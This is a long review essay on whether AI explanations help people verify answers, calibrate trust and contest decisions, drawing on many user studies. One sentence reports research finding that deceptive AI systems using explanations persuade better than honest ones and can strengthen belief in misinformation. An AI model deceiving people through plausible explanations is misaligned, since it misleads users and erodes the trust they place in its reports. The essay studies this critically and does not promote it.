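Being able to verify a model's answers is valuable even if the model is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. Their model is right only 10 percent of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. If they accept its right answers and work out the rest themselves, Avery's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent, and Blake's to 55 percent.

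The third premise is the most doubtful. Experienced photographers know that a camera's automatic exposure goes wrong in snow, so they override it there and leave it on elsewhere. They can tell the camera's good settings from its bad ones without verifying any particular setting. Fok and Weld accept that people can achieve complementary performance this way, but doubt that explanations help much.

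### Certificates, mazes and film reviews

Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a certificate, the computer-science term for information that makes an answer quick to check. Suppose someone asks whether you can paint each point of a network in one of three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 100 points has 3¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every large network. But anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. A valid colouring proves that the answer is yes, regardless of who found it or how.

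A highlighted path through a maze works the same way. Finding the path may take a long search, but checking it only means following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. The check is one-sided, because the maze may still have a solution even if the highlighted path crosses a wall.

Highlighting the text that supports a model's answer makes some answers easy to check. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, one highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough. Highlights are much less useful for checking whether a review is positive. In Fok and Weld's example, a model labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects near the beginning, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. To discover this, a person has to read the whole review, which is the task the model was supposed to help with.

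Whether a user can check an answer also depends on the exact question. Suppose a maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest. A path to one exit does not show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would solve this, but the user would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, because a certificate is valid however somebody found it. If a person guesses an answer and then proves it, the proof is valid even though it does not describe how they arrived at the answer. The weights of a large linear model describe exactly how it reached its answer, but a user could not tell from them whether the answer was right.

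In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) extend the idea to a person who questions a language model and may make mistakes while checking. They call the goal "verifiability without transparency", since the person never looks inside the model. For example, if a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one, an organiser who checks a single requirement at random has a 5 percent chance of finding the problem, and so might as well check all 20.

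Other tasks allow stronger checks. When a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, a standard random test catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so a wrong answer passes five tests at most 1 time in 32 if the person checking makes no mistakes. But a person who carries out each test correctly 95 percent of the time will complete all five without a mistake only 77 percent of the time, and may otherwise reject a right answer. Zhang and colleagues proved general versions of these limits, but their simulations used language models both to give the answers and to check them, so nobody yet knows how reliably people would check the answers.

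### The 29 tasks

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. In 21 of them, the person and model together did not beat the better of the two working alone. In three, they did, but they also did when people saw only the model's answer and confidence, so it is unclear what the explanation contributed. In the remaining five, a maze task and four kinds of question answering, they did with the help of an explanation. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations let people check the model's answer in these five tasks and in none of the others.

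The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing the results. In 17 of the 21 failures, the explanation highlighted words or showed the importance of features, so we cannot tell from the table whether these explanations failed because people could not use them for checking or because of some other weakness.

Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as a yes-or-no property, so a team that does even slightly worse than the model alone fails. Most teams fall short of the standard. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis designed to update itself, found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

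How well a person and an AI perform together depends heavily on which of them is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which teams beat both members by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Some of the 21 failures may therefore have occurred because the model was much better than the people, who could add little whatever explanation they were given.

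An explanation can also help a person without making an answer verifiable. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments. In one, three kinds of explanation all improved people's ability to detect deceptive texts, although Fok and Weld give this as a typical task where explanations do not allow verification. Their claim is therefore too strong unless "help" means complementary performance. The result is still consistent with their table, because improving on a person's own performance is easier than also beating the model. In the other experiment, on whether texts were positive or negative, the explanations gave people little that they did not already have.

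### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the maze experiments in Fok and Weld's table. The researchers suspected that people accept wrong advice when checking it takes too much effort, and that explanations had not helped in earlier experiments because reading them was about as much work as doing the task.

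In five experiments, 731 people recruited online worked on mazes with four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. People in a pilot study were right 83.5 percent of the time without AI help. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

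| Size of maze | Estimated reduction in over-reliance from showing the path | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

These numbers are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not percentages. The interval for the largest mazes excludes zero, so the path clearly helped there. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce over-reliance when the task is hard but not when it is easy. The first half is better supported than the second, because the interval for the smallest mazes is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one found in the largest mazes.

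In later experiments, when the researchers wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium and large mazes, and did no better than people without an explanation. A bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze, instead of one cent, reduced over-reliance. When the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw this version. A program that can colour the path blue has already detected the error, however, so it could withdraw the suggestion instead.

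The results fit Fok and Weld's argument well, but each wrong suggestion came with a path that exposed the mistake, and real models rarely provide such ideal explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also started two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early because the effects seemed small. They think the passages were too easy to skim, which would fit their theory, but these studies suggest that the result may not carry over easily to ordinary reading.

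### Showing evidence instead of an explanation

If Fok and Weld are right, a passage that a person can check an answer against should be more useful than an argument that the answer is correct. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this. They asked 162 lay people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

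| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI-written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (approximate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last row can be calculated from the two above it and the fact that 30 percent of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, because people with explanations accepted nearly all the right answers as well as most of the wrong ones. People with paragraphs rejected more of the right answers, about 16 percent. The paragraphs were clearly better for someone whose job is to catch errors.

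*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports a similar pattern. An AI judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model and was right 87.7 percent of the time, against 80.6 percent for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right more often, by 71.3 to 60.5 percent. Having people judge those sentences without any explanation raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Showing them search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3 percent. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence led people to rely too much on the AI.

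This is one of the few realistic cases of complementary performance where the AI is stronger than the person, and part of the gain came just from dividing the work. The gain may also be temporary, because once people had practice, the evidence stopped helping them and the more directive kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

Explanations need not cause over-reliance when evidence is also available. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 non-experts saw an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open two source documents. They used the AI's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong, and these rates did not differ significantly between people with and without written explanations. But the explanations reduced checking. Of the people without an explanation, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55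 to 57 percent of those who had one.

### Decisions that nobody can check in time

People often demand explanations for predictions about the future, but nobody can verify today whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default. Fok and Weld acknowledge this limit, and their argument offers little hope for explanations in lending and sentencing. But a person can still check whether the model had the right information. A loan officer who learns that a score depends on a late payment can look up whether the payment was late.

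The uncertainty also makes it harder to say when people rely on a model too much. Suppose the invented lender approves two applicants with high debt and no late payment, each with a 20 percent risk, and one defaults. Many experiments would count following the model as a mistake for the applicant who defaulted and as correct for the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts reliance as appropriate if the person had reason to expect the model to do better than they would. If a model is right 99.999 percent of the time and a person 60 percent, an unsure person should follow the model, even in the rare cases when it turns out to be wrong.

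The second standard seems fairer for predictions about the future. Even by that standard, the people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues who accepted nearly every answer relied on the model too much, because accepting every answer would have made them right 70 percent of the time, and people who read the article did much better. The standard also requires an estimate of how good the model is, which lay users usually have to get from someone else.

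Fok and Weld's argument is about single decisions. They grant that faithful explanations may teach people a model's strengths and weaknesses over time. Some evidence suggests that people can learn from explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants studied an AI's decisions with highlighted explanations and then predicted new decisions. Of the 23 who predicted at least 80 percent correctly, 12 could name the AI's rule and nine named a wrong one. Results varied widely even when the explanations were fully correct.

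*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats predicting a model's output as the main way users benefit from explanations. But a person who can predict the output still needs to know when it will be wrong. Someone could learn that the pneumonia model gives asthmatics a low risk without trusting the model any less.

### Whether testing is enough

Shen argues that people do not need to understand a model to trust it. The argument distinguishes four levels of access. At level 0, people do not know that the model exists. At level 1, they know about it and can see some inputs and outputs. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any data, and at level 3 they can also see how it works.

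1. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave in a certain way on certain cases.
2. People with level 2 access can measure how it behaves on any cases they choose.
3. Level 2 is therefore sufficient for judging whether to trust it, and the understanding that level 3 adds is not necessary.
4. For complex models, understanding without running them is not sufficient, just as a good theory of how a drug works does not replace a trial.
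5. On many real problems, running the model is therefore necessary as well.

The fourth step is convincing, because even the lender's four-line table of scores does not show how many borrowers default. Shen makes an exception for simple models, which people can judge by reading them. This is hardly an exception, since anyone who works out the lender's four scores by hand is in effect running the model on paper.

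The second step is harder than it looks, because testers need suitable cases with known outcomes to find out whether a model's outputs are right. Shen distinguishes estimation, where testers have such cases, from inference, where they must reason from other evidence. Early medical models did well on data from one hospital, and some developers wrongly concluded that the models would do well at another.

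A tester can sometimes predict how accurate a model will be in a new setting without looking inside it. Suppose a diagnostic model is correct for 95 percent of adults and 60 percent of children. At a hospital where 90 percent of patients are adults, its accuracy is 91.5 percent. At one where only 30 percent are adults, it would be 70.5 percent. A tester at the first hospital can predict this drop by counting errors separately for adults and children, provided that the model's accuracy within each group is the same at both hospitals.

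The method fails when the same kind of patient has different outcomes in the new setting, as asthmatics would have had if hospitals had stopped treating them first. Someone with level 2 access could have switched asthma on and off in the pneumonia network and seen that the predicted risk was lower with asthma. But they would have had to think of trying it, and good test results would have given them no reason to single out asthma. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 10¹⁵ possible patients, too many to check them all. The researchers found the pattern because they could read it in a simpler model.

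Shen accepts that understanding a model is especially useful for finding such faults. Another example is an image classifier that recognised chocolate sauce by the presence of a spoon. Someone who knows this can predict that it will fail on pictures without spoons before collecting any. Shen adds that understanding a model takes less data than testing it and can reveal problems nobody had specified in advance, such as a kind of unfairness. Given these points, interpretability is dispensable only when testers have the right data and know what to look for.

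There are also changes that neither method would reveal. Suppose the economy improves and only 40 in 100 applicants with both a late payment and high debt would now default. The lender's model still gives them a score of 70, and anyone who reads its formula will get the same number. The lender refuses all of these applicants, so its records will never show that the score is too high. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them.

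Most lay users are at level 0 or 1, so other people have to run these tests. Shen compares developers to lawyers, who select and present the evidence, and users to a jury, who draw their own conclusions from it. But a jury hears from both sides, while users often hear only from the company that wants them to use the model.

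## How explanations change lay users' trust

A loan applicant who is refused and cannot test the lender's model may have only the lender's explanation to judge it by. Ideally, explanations would lead people to trust good models more and bad models less. Researchers have run many experiments to test this, and the results depend partly on what they count as trust.

### How researchers measure trust

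The easiest way to measure trust is a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can rely on this system". Researchers can also measure reliance by counting how often people follow the model. A third method, and the only one of the three that detects over-reliance, is to count separately how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that studies have mostly measured trust, although trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

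Suppose a model judges 100 loan applications and gets 80 right. Two loan officers each follow it 80 times and rate their trust in it at five out of seven on a questionnaire. The first follows all 80 right outputs and none of the wrong ones, while the second follows 64 right outputs and 16 wrong ones, which is 80 percent of each. Their ratings and rates of agreement are identical, but only the first officer can tell when the model is wrong. A third officer rates their trust at two out of seven but follows the model every time because the bank requires it.

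Trust can also affect how much people check. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people with higher trust scores used the AI's explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the source documents less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Both correlations are weak, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation between people. They also do not show which came first, since checking the documents and finding a mistake could lower someone's trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figures but calls the questionnaire a measure of "subjective reliance" rather than trust.

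### Explanations without content

In 1978 the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published experiments on "placebic" reasons, which contain no information. An example is "We refused your loan because you did not meet our criteria for approval". According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Langer and colleagues found that people notice when nobody gives them a reason, but may be satisfied with a placebic one. They proposed that people consider a reason's content carefully only if something, such as a larger inconvenience, prompts them to.

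In a small 2019 laboratory study, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations, which give no real information, in an app that recommended meals. People who received them reported about as much trust as people who received real explanations. Explanations can also help a system mislead people on purpose. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation.

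### An unfair model with an impressive display

An explanation can contain a lot of accurate information and still omit what matters. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the American bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. On records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, it was right 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 94.8 percent for simply predicting that everyone would pass.

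The researchers recruited people online, and 83 passed an attention check. Each person saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each would pass. The model was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied how much information came with it.

| Group | People | Information shown | Average trust score | Fair across races? (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28 | The model's origin, the candidate's profile and the prediction | 16.8 | 3.9 |
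| Model | 27 | The above, plus accuracy figures | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| Everything | 28 | The above, plus charts of the candidate's features and profiles of three similar candidates | 25.3 | 4.8 |

The researchers showed only true information on the screen, but they chose it to mislead. The long list of features suggested that the model used all of them, although it used only race and gender. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model failed every Black man.

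People who saw everything were more satisfied with the explanation and agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, against 69.5 percent in the other two groups combined. They also over-relied on the model more often, wrongly following it in 89.3 percent of errors, against 75.3 percent. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

Twelve of the 28 people in the baseline group mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written comments, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what drove the predictions, and none identified it fully. People described the model as fair in 19 comments.

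The model never changed, so the extra trust was unwarranted. People in the last group saw all the information together, so the experiment cannot show which piece raised their trust. The profiles may also have raised agreement without raising trust. Someone who sees that three similar candidates passed may predict a pass for that reason, and the model predicts a pass for everyone except Black men. Trust scores also rose, however, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

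The experiment shows how easily a company could gain people's trust by choosing which true facts to display. It does not show that lay people overlook discrimination when someone points it out, because nobody saw a relevant explanation, such as "this model uses only race and gender". Accurate information also caused problems in the apartment-price experiments, where the visible weights made people worse at correcting the model.

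### Telling people about a model's limitations

Developers might try to prevent misplaced trust by warning users about a model's weaknesses. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning with a representative sample of 418 people from the UK. Each participant viewed 15 images of skin lesions, each shown with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how familiar that kind of image was to the model, and a saliency map. For each image, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The most accurate tenth of participants earned a bonus.

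Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. One gave no example predictions. Three gave two examples each, either both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The last gave one of each and included a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. The researchers also divided the images into five sets, and the model did better on some than others.

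The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the model's performance on the images that person saw. The example predictions made no reliable difference. The group that learned about the limitation differed from the group without examples on the case-by-case ratings, but only for some of the six measures of performance. The two groups did not differ reliably on a general trust questionnaire after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI.

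These results only weakly support disclosing limitations. The people who read the warning had also seen two examples, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the same kinds of examples without it. Every participant received the scores and the saliency map, so the experiment cannot show the effect of giving an explanation compared with giving none.

The set of images people saw accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, while the introduction added about 3 percent. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how well the model was doing, but part of the images' effect may come from how they measured calibration. If everyone rated every prediction at 70 without noticing the model's performance, people whose images it got right 70 percent of the time would look perfectly calibrated, while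 those whose images it got right 50 percent of the time would be 20 points off. The set of images explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that participants' calibration improved over the 15 images, but they could not fit a reliable statistical model of how it changed. Only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, so participants had little to learn from. A patient using a skin-cancer app at home often wouldn't know the true diagnosis either.

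Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were strongly correlated (between 0.87 and 0.93). Participants apparently did not separate these ideas without guidance, although researchers have good reasons to do so.

People's impressions of a model can also change when its performance stays the same. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) report three experiments in which people gave a system feedback. When people judged a program that located objects in pictures, all groups thought it was getting less accurate, although its accuracy was constant. Those who corrected the program's boxes around the objects trusted it less than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Correcting the program did not lower trust when people instead adjusted a list of words that indicated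 a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. All groups in that task thought the program was improving, although its accuracy was again constant.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Language models can write an explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how such explanations affect people who cannot easily check the answers. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and knew the basics, but could rarely solve the problems.

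Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group of 25 saw only the answer. Four other groups of 25 also saw either the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
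|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning led people to accept many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones, so it helped. The two-sided format had the same overall accuracy but made people more cautious, which is better when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. These figures only partly support the study's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided format helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

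The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3 percent, and lowest in the group with both arguments, at 40.9 percent. These differences are uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and the gap between accepting 54.2 and 46.9 percent of them could easily be due to chance.

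Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

| Shown with the answer | "I know it" | "I might, with time" | "I cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Full reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
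| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best without an explanation and worst with arguments on both sides, perhaps because a fluent counterargument made them doubt a correct solution. This result probably rests on few judgements, since the researchers chose problems that participants were unlikely to know. The two-sided format was most useful to people who might have solved the problem with more time. Those who could not solve it did slightly better with the full reasoning. In the last column, which is the most relevant to lay users, every kind of explanation was better than no explanation, but accuracy never exceeded 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

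People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them judge answers correctly. In 83 percent of cases, people said the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, although another model had written that argument afterwards. They said this of the full reasoning in only 56.5 percent of cases. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. Feeling that they understand may lead people to accept an answer, much as the illusion of explanatory depth leads them to overrate their knowledge. But people who had already decided that an answer was right may also have rated its explanation more generously.

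### Doctors and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied both lay people and subject experts. They used a type of neural network that first predicts concepts with familiar names and then bases its output on them. For a picture of a skin condition, the concepts might include "plaque" and "scale". Users could see the predicted concepts, and some could also change one to see whether the output changed, which the researchers call an intervention.

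The lay study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played the card game blackjack while a model suggested moves. The eight groups differed in the model's accuracy and in what participants saw. The concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide.

| | Moves that agreed with the model | Correct moves |
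|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Accurate model, concepts shown | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model, no explanation | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Less accurate model, concepts shown | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Here the explanations increased both agreement and accuracy. However, both effects were barely statistically significant, and the researchers ran several tests. Players can also check a concept such as the total of their cards at a glance, which fits Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify.

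The results were less encouraging when players intervened by changing concepts. They agreed with the model 86.7 percent of the time, against 77.1 percent when they changed nothing, but their moves were not significantly more accurate. Furby and colleagues suspect that players trusted the model too much. Some of the increase may come from how the study counted agreement, because a move could match either the model's original suggestion or a later one. Agreement with the original suggestion was about the same whether or not players changed anything.

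The expert study had only 12 participants, all doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten images with the help of a model that was right about seven of them. They agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6 percent of the time when they changed concepts and 81.8 percent of the time when they didn't. Furby and colleagues infer that changing concepts brought the experts' trust closer to the model's accuracy of 70 percent.

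This inference is doubtful. Experts may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. A person can also agree with a model as often as it is right but in the wrong cases, as the two loan officers show. Experts who made changes were right about as often (78.6 percent of the time) as those who made none (78.0 percent). The two studies also used different tasks, so they cannot show that experts respond to explanations differently from lay people.

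### What explanations do on average

Previous experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only where the AI alone did better than both people alone and people working with it. An influential early study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), therefore used an AI about as accurate as its participants. On three datasets, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this advantage. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

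Later research broadly agrees that the average benefit of explanations is small. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People who had an AI with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. But in a comparison covering 7,706 participants, they outperformed people who had the same kind of help without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations, or about four percentile points, so most of the gain comes from the AI's answers.

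Even the 0.09 may be too high, because the advantage was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias (from poor randomisation, for example) and 0.05 in studies with a low risk, which is not statistically different from zero. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactual explanations.

Explanations have a clearer relationship with trust itself. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable AI systems were and how much users trusted them. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main influence on it. This correlation does not show whether the additional trust was deserved.

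Averages can also hide the effects of explanations when helpful and harmful ones cancel out. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that the researchers' intervention helped, five that it did harm and six that it had no clear effect. The interventions included explanations and other changes to how people worked with the AI. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, which reviews 20 papers on explainability, also found mixed results. Heatmaps helped people with complex visual tasks, but showing several explanations at once increased mental effort.

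Some positive results come from lay people doing realistic tasks. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* found that lay readers of radiology reports made more accurate decisions when the AI explained its output. The improvement remained after the researchers accounted for whether the AI was right, so people were not just copying a better model. However, the researchers scored the majority vote of several readers, so a patient reading alone might benefit less.

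The form of an explanation can also matter. A counterfactual explanation might give a single value, such as "you would have got the loan with an income of $40,000", or a range, such as "with any income between $38,000 and $60,000". *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that ranges increased reliance compared with no explanation, while single values had no significant effect. The study measured what people did because questionnaires can be unreliable and people may misread the questions. However, greater reliance is an improvement only if the answers people rely on are right.

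More explanation can also reduce trust in a system that deserves it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software that plans actions from its goals and beliefs. People trusted a reliable system less when it gave a full explanation than when it gave none. They trusted it more when it explained only why it had chosen one action over another, which supports Miller's view that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. However, they did not consistently prefer these shorter explanations, which is further evidence against choosing explanations by popularity.

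Doctors seem to benefit more often than the averages suggest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and improved diagnosis in 23 of 34. In one study, showing similar examples raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. Doctors can compare an explanation with what they see in the scan, which patients usually cannot do. But these counts give small and large studies equal weight, and some of the improvements may have come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations.

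### Whether models can replace the participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have asked whether language models could take part instead. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave versions of five earlier human studies to 14 models that can process text and images, to see whether the models ranked explanations in the same order as people had. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

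Kenny and colleagues did not expect the models to reproduce people's scores. They compare the models to faulty thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar. Suppose people accept 80 percent of wrong answers with one explanation and 70 percent with another. Models that accept 95 and 88 percent would still rank the two explanations correctly, but models that accept 95 and 96 percent would not. The method therefore works best when explanations have very different effects on people, but Haag's results suggest the differences are often small.

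The study of reliance compared only three conditions: no AI, an AI that highlighted important features, and an AI that showed similar cases. The correlation between the models' ordering of these conditions and the human ordering averaged 0.67 and was positive for all 14 models. But a random ordering of three conditions would give a correlation of at least 0.5 half of the time. Only four models matched the human order exactly, while nine swapped two neighbouring conditions. The models' agreement with one another is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they probably learned from much of the same text.

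Kenny and colleagues ran a second version of this study with a text-classification task, but left it out of the main results because the models did so well without help that explanations could hardly improve their scores. A model standing in for a lay user needs to lack the knowledge a lay user lacks, which will probably become harder to arrange as models improve. The researchers recommend using models to narrow down the candidate explanations before testing them on people. They measured reliance by overall accuracy, so it remains unknown whether the same wrong answers would mislead both a model and a person.

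## Explanations that let a person contest a decision

Most experiments on trust involve people who can choose whether to follow a model. A refused loan applicant has no such choice, because the lender has already followed the model. The applicant needs to know whether there are grounds for a challenge, and an explanation that makes them feel better about the refusal mainly helps the lender.

Lipton sets two conditions for an explanation to be useful for contesting a decision. It must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions, meaning statements that somebody could show to be false. There must also be a way to dispute those statements and have the decision changed if they are false.

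A statement can be falsifiable even if the applicant has no way to show that it is false. Suppose the invented lender's letter contained one of the following statements:

| Statement in the letter | Who could show that it is false |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our criteria" | Hardly anyone, because it names no criteria |
| "You made a late payment in March" | The applicant, with a bank statement |
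| "Without the late payment, your score would be 20" | Anyone who can rerun the model |
| "Of borrowers like you, 70 in 100 default" | Anyone with the lender's records of past loans |

Only the second statement gives the applicant something to dispute without help.

### The smallest change that alters the output

The third statement is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions. In their example, a person who earns £30,000 is told that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and argued that explanations can do this without describing how the model works.

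To find a counterfactual, a program searches for a changed case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x but gets the desired output y′. Wachter and colleagues write this as

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model and d measures the distance between the two cases. The first term is the penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is the penalty for changing the person's features. The program raises λ step by step, which makes a miss more and more expensive, until the output is close enough to y′. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

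The answer depends heavily on how the developer measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

which adds up the changes in all the features k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, or how far a typical person is from the median on that feature. If typical borrowers are $10,000 from the median income and two years from the median length of employment, a change of $10,000 counts as much as a change of two years. Adding absolute differences also favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone, which keeps the explanation short.

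Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the program reported that the student would get an average prediction with a grade average of 8.4, far above the usual American maximum of about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. This measure counts a point of grade average the same as a point on the exam, although exam scores vary much more. With the measure above, the program left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

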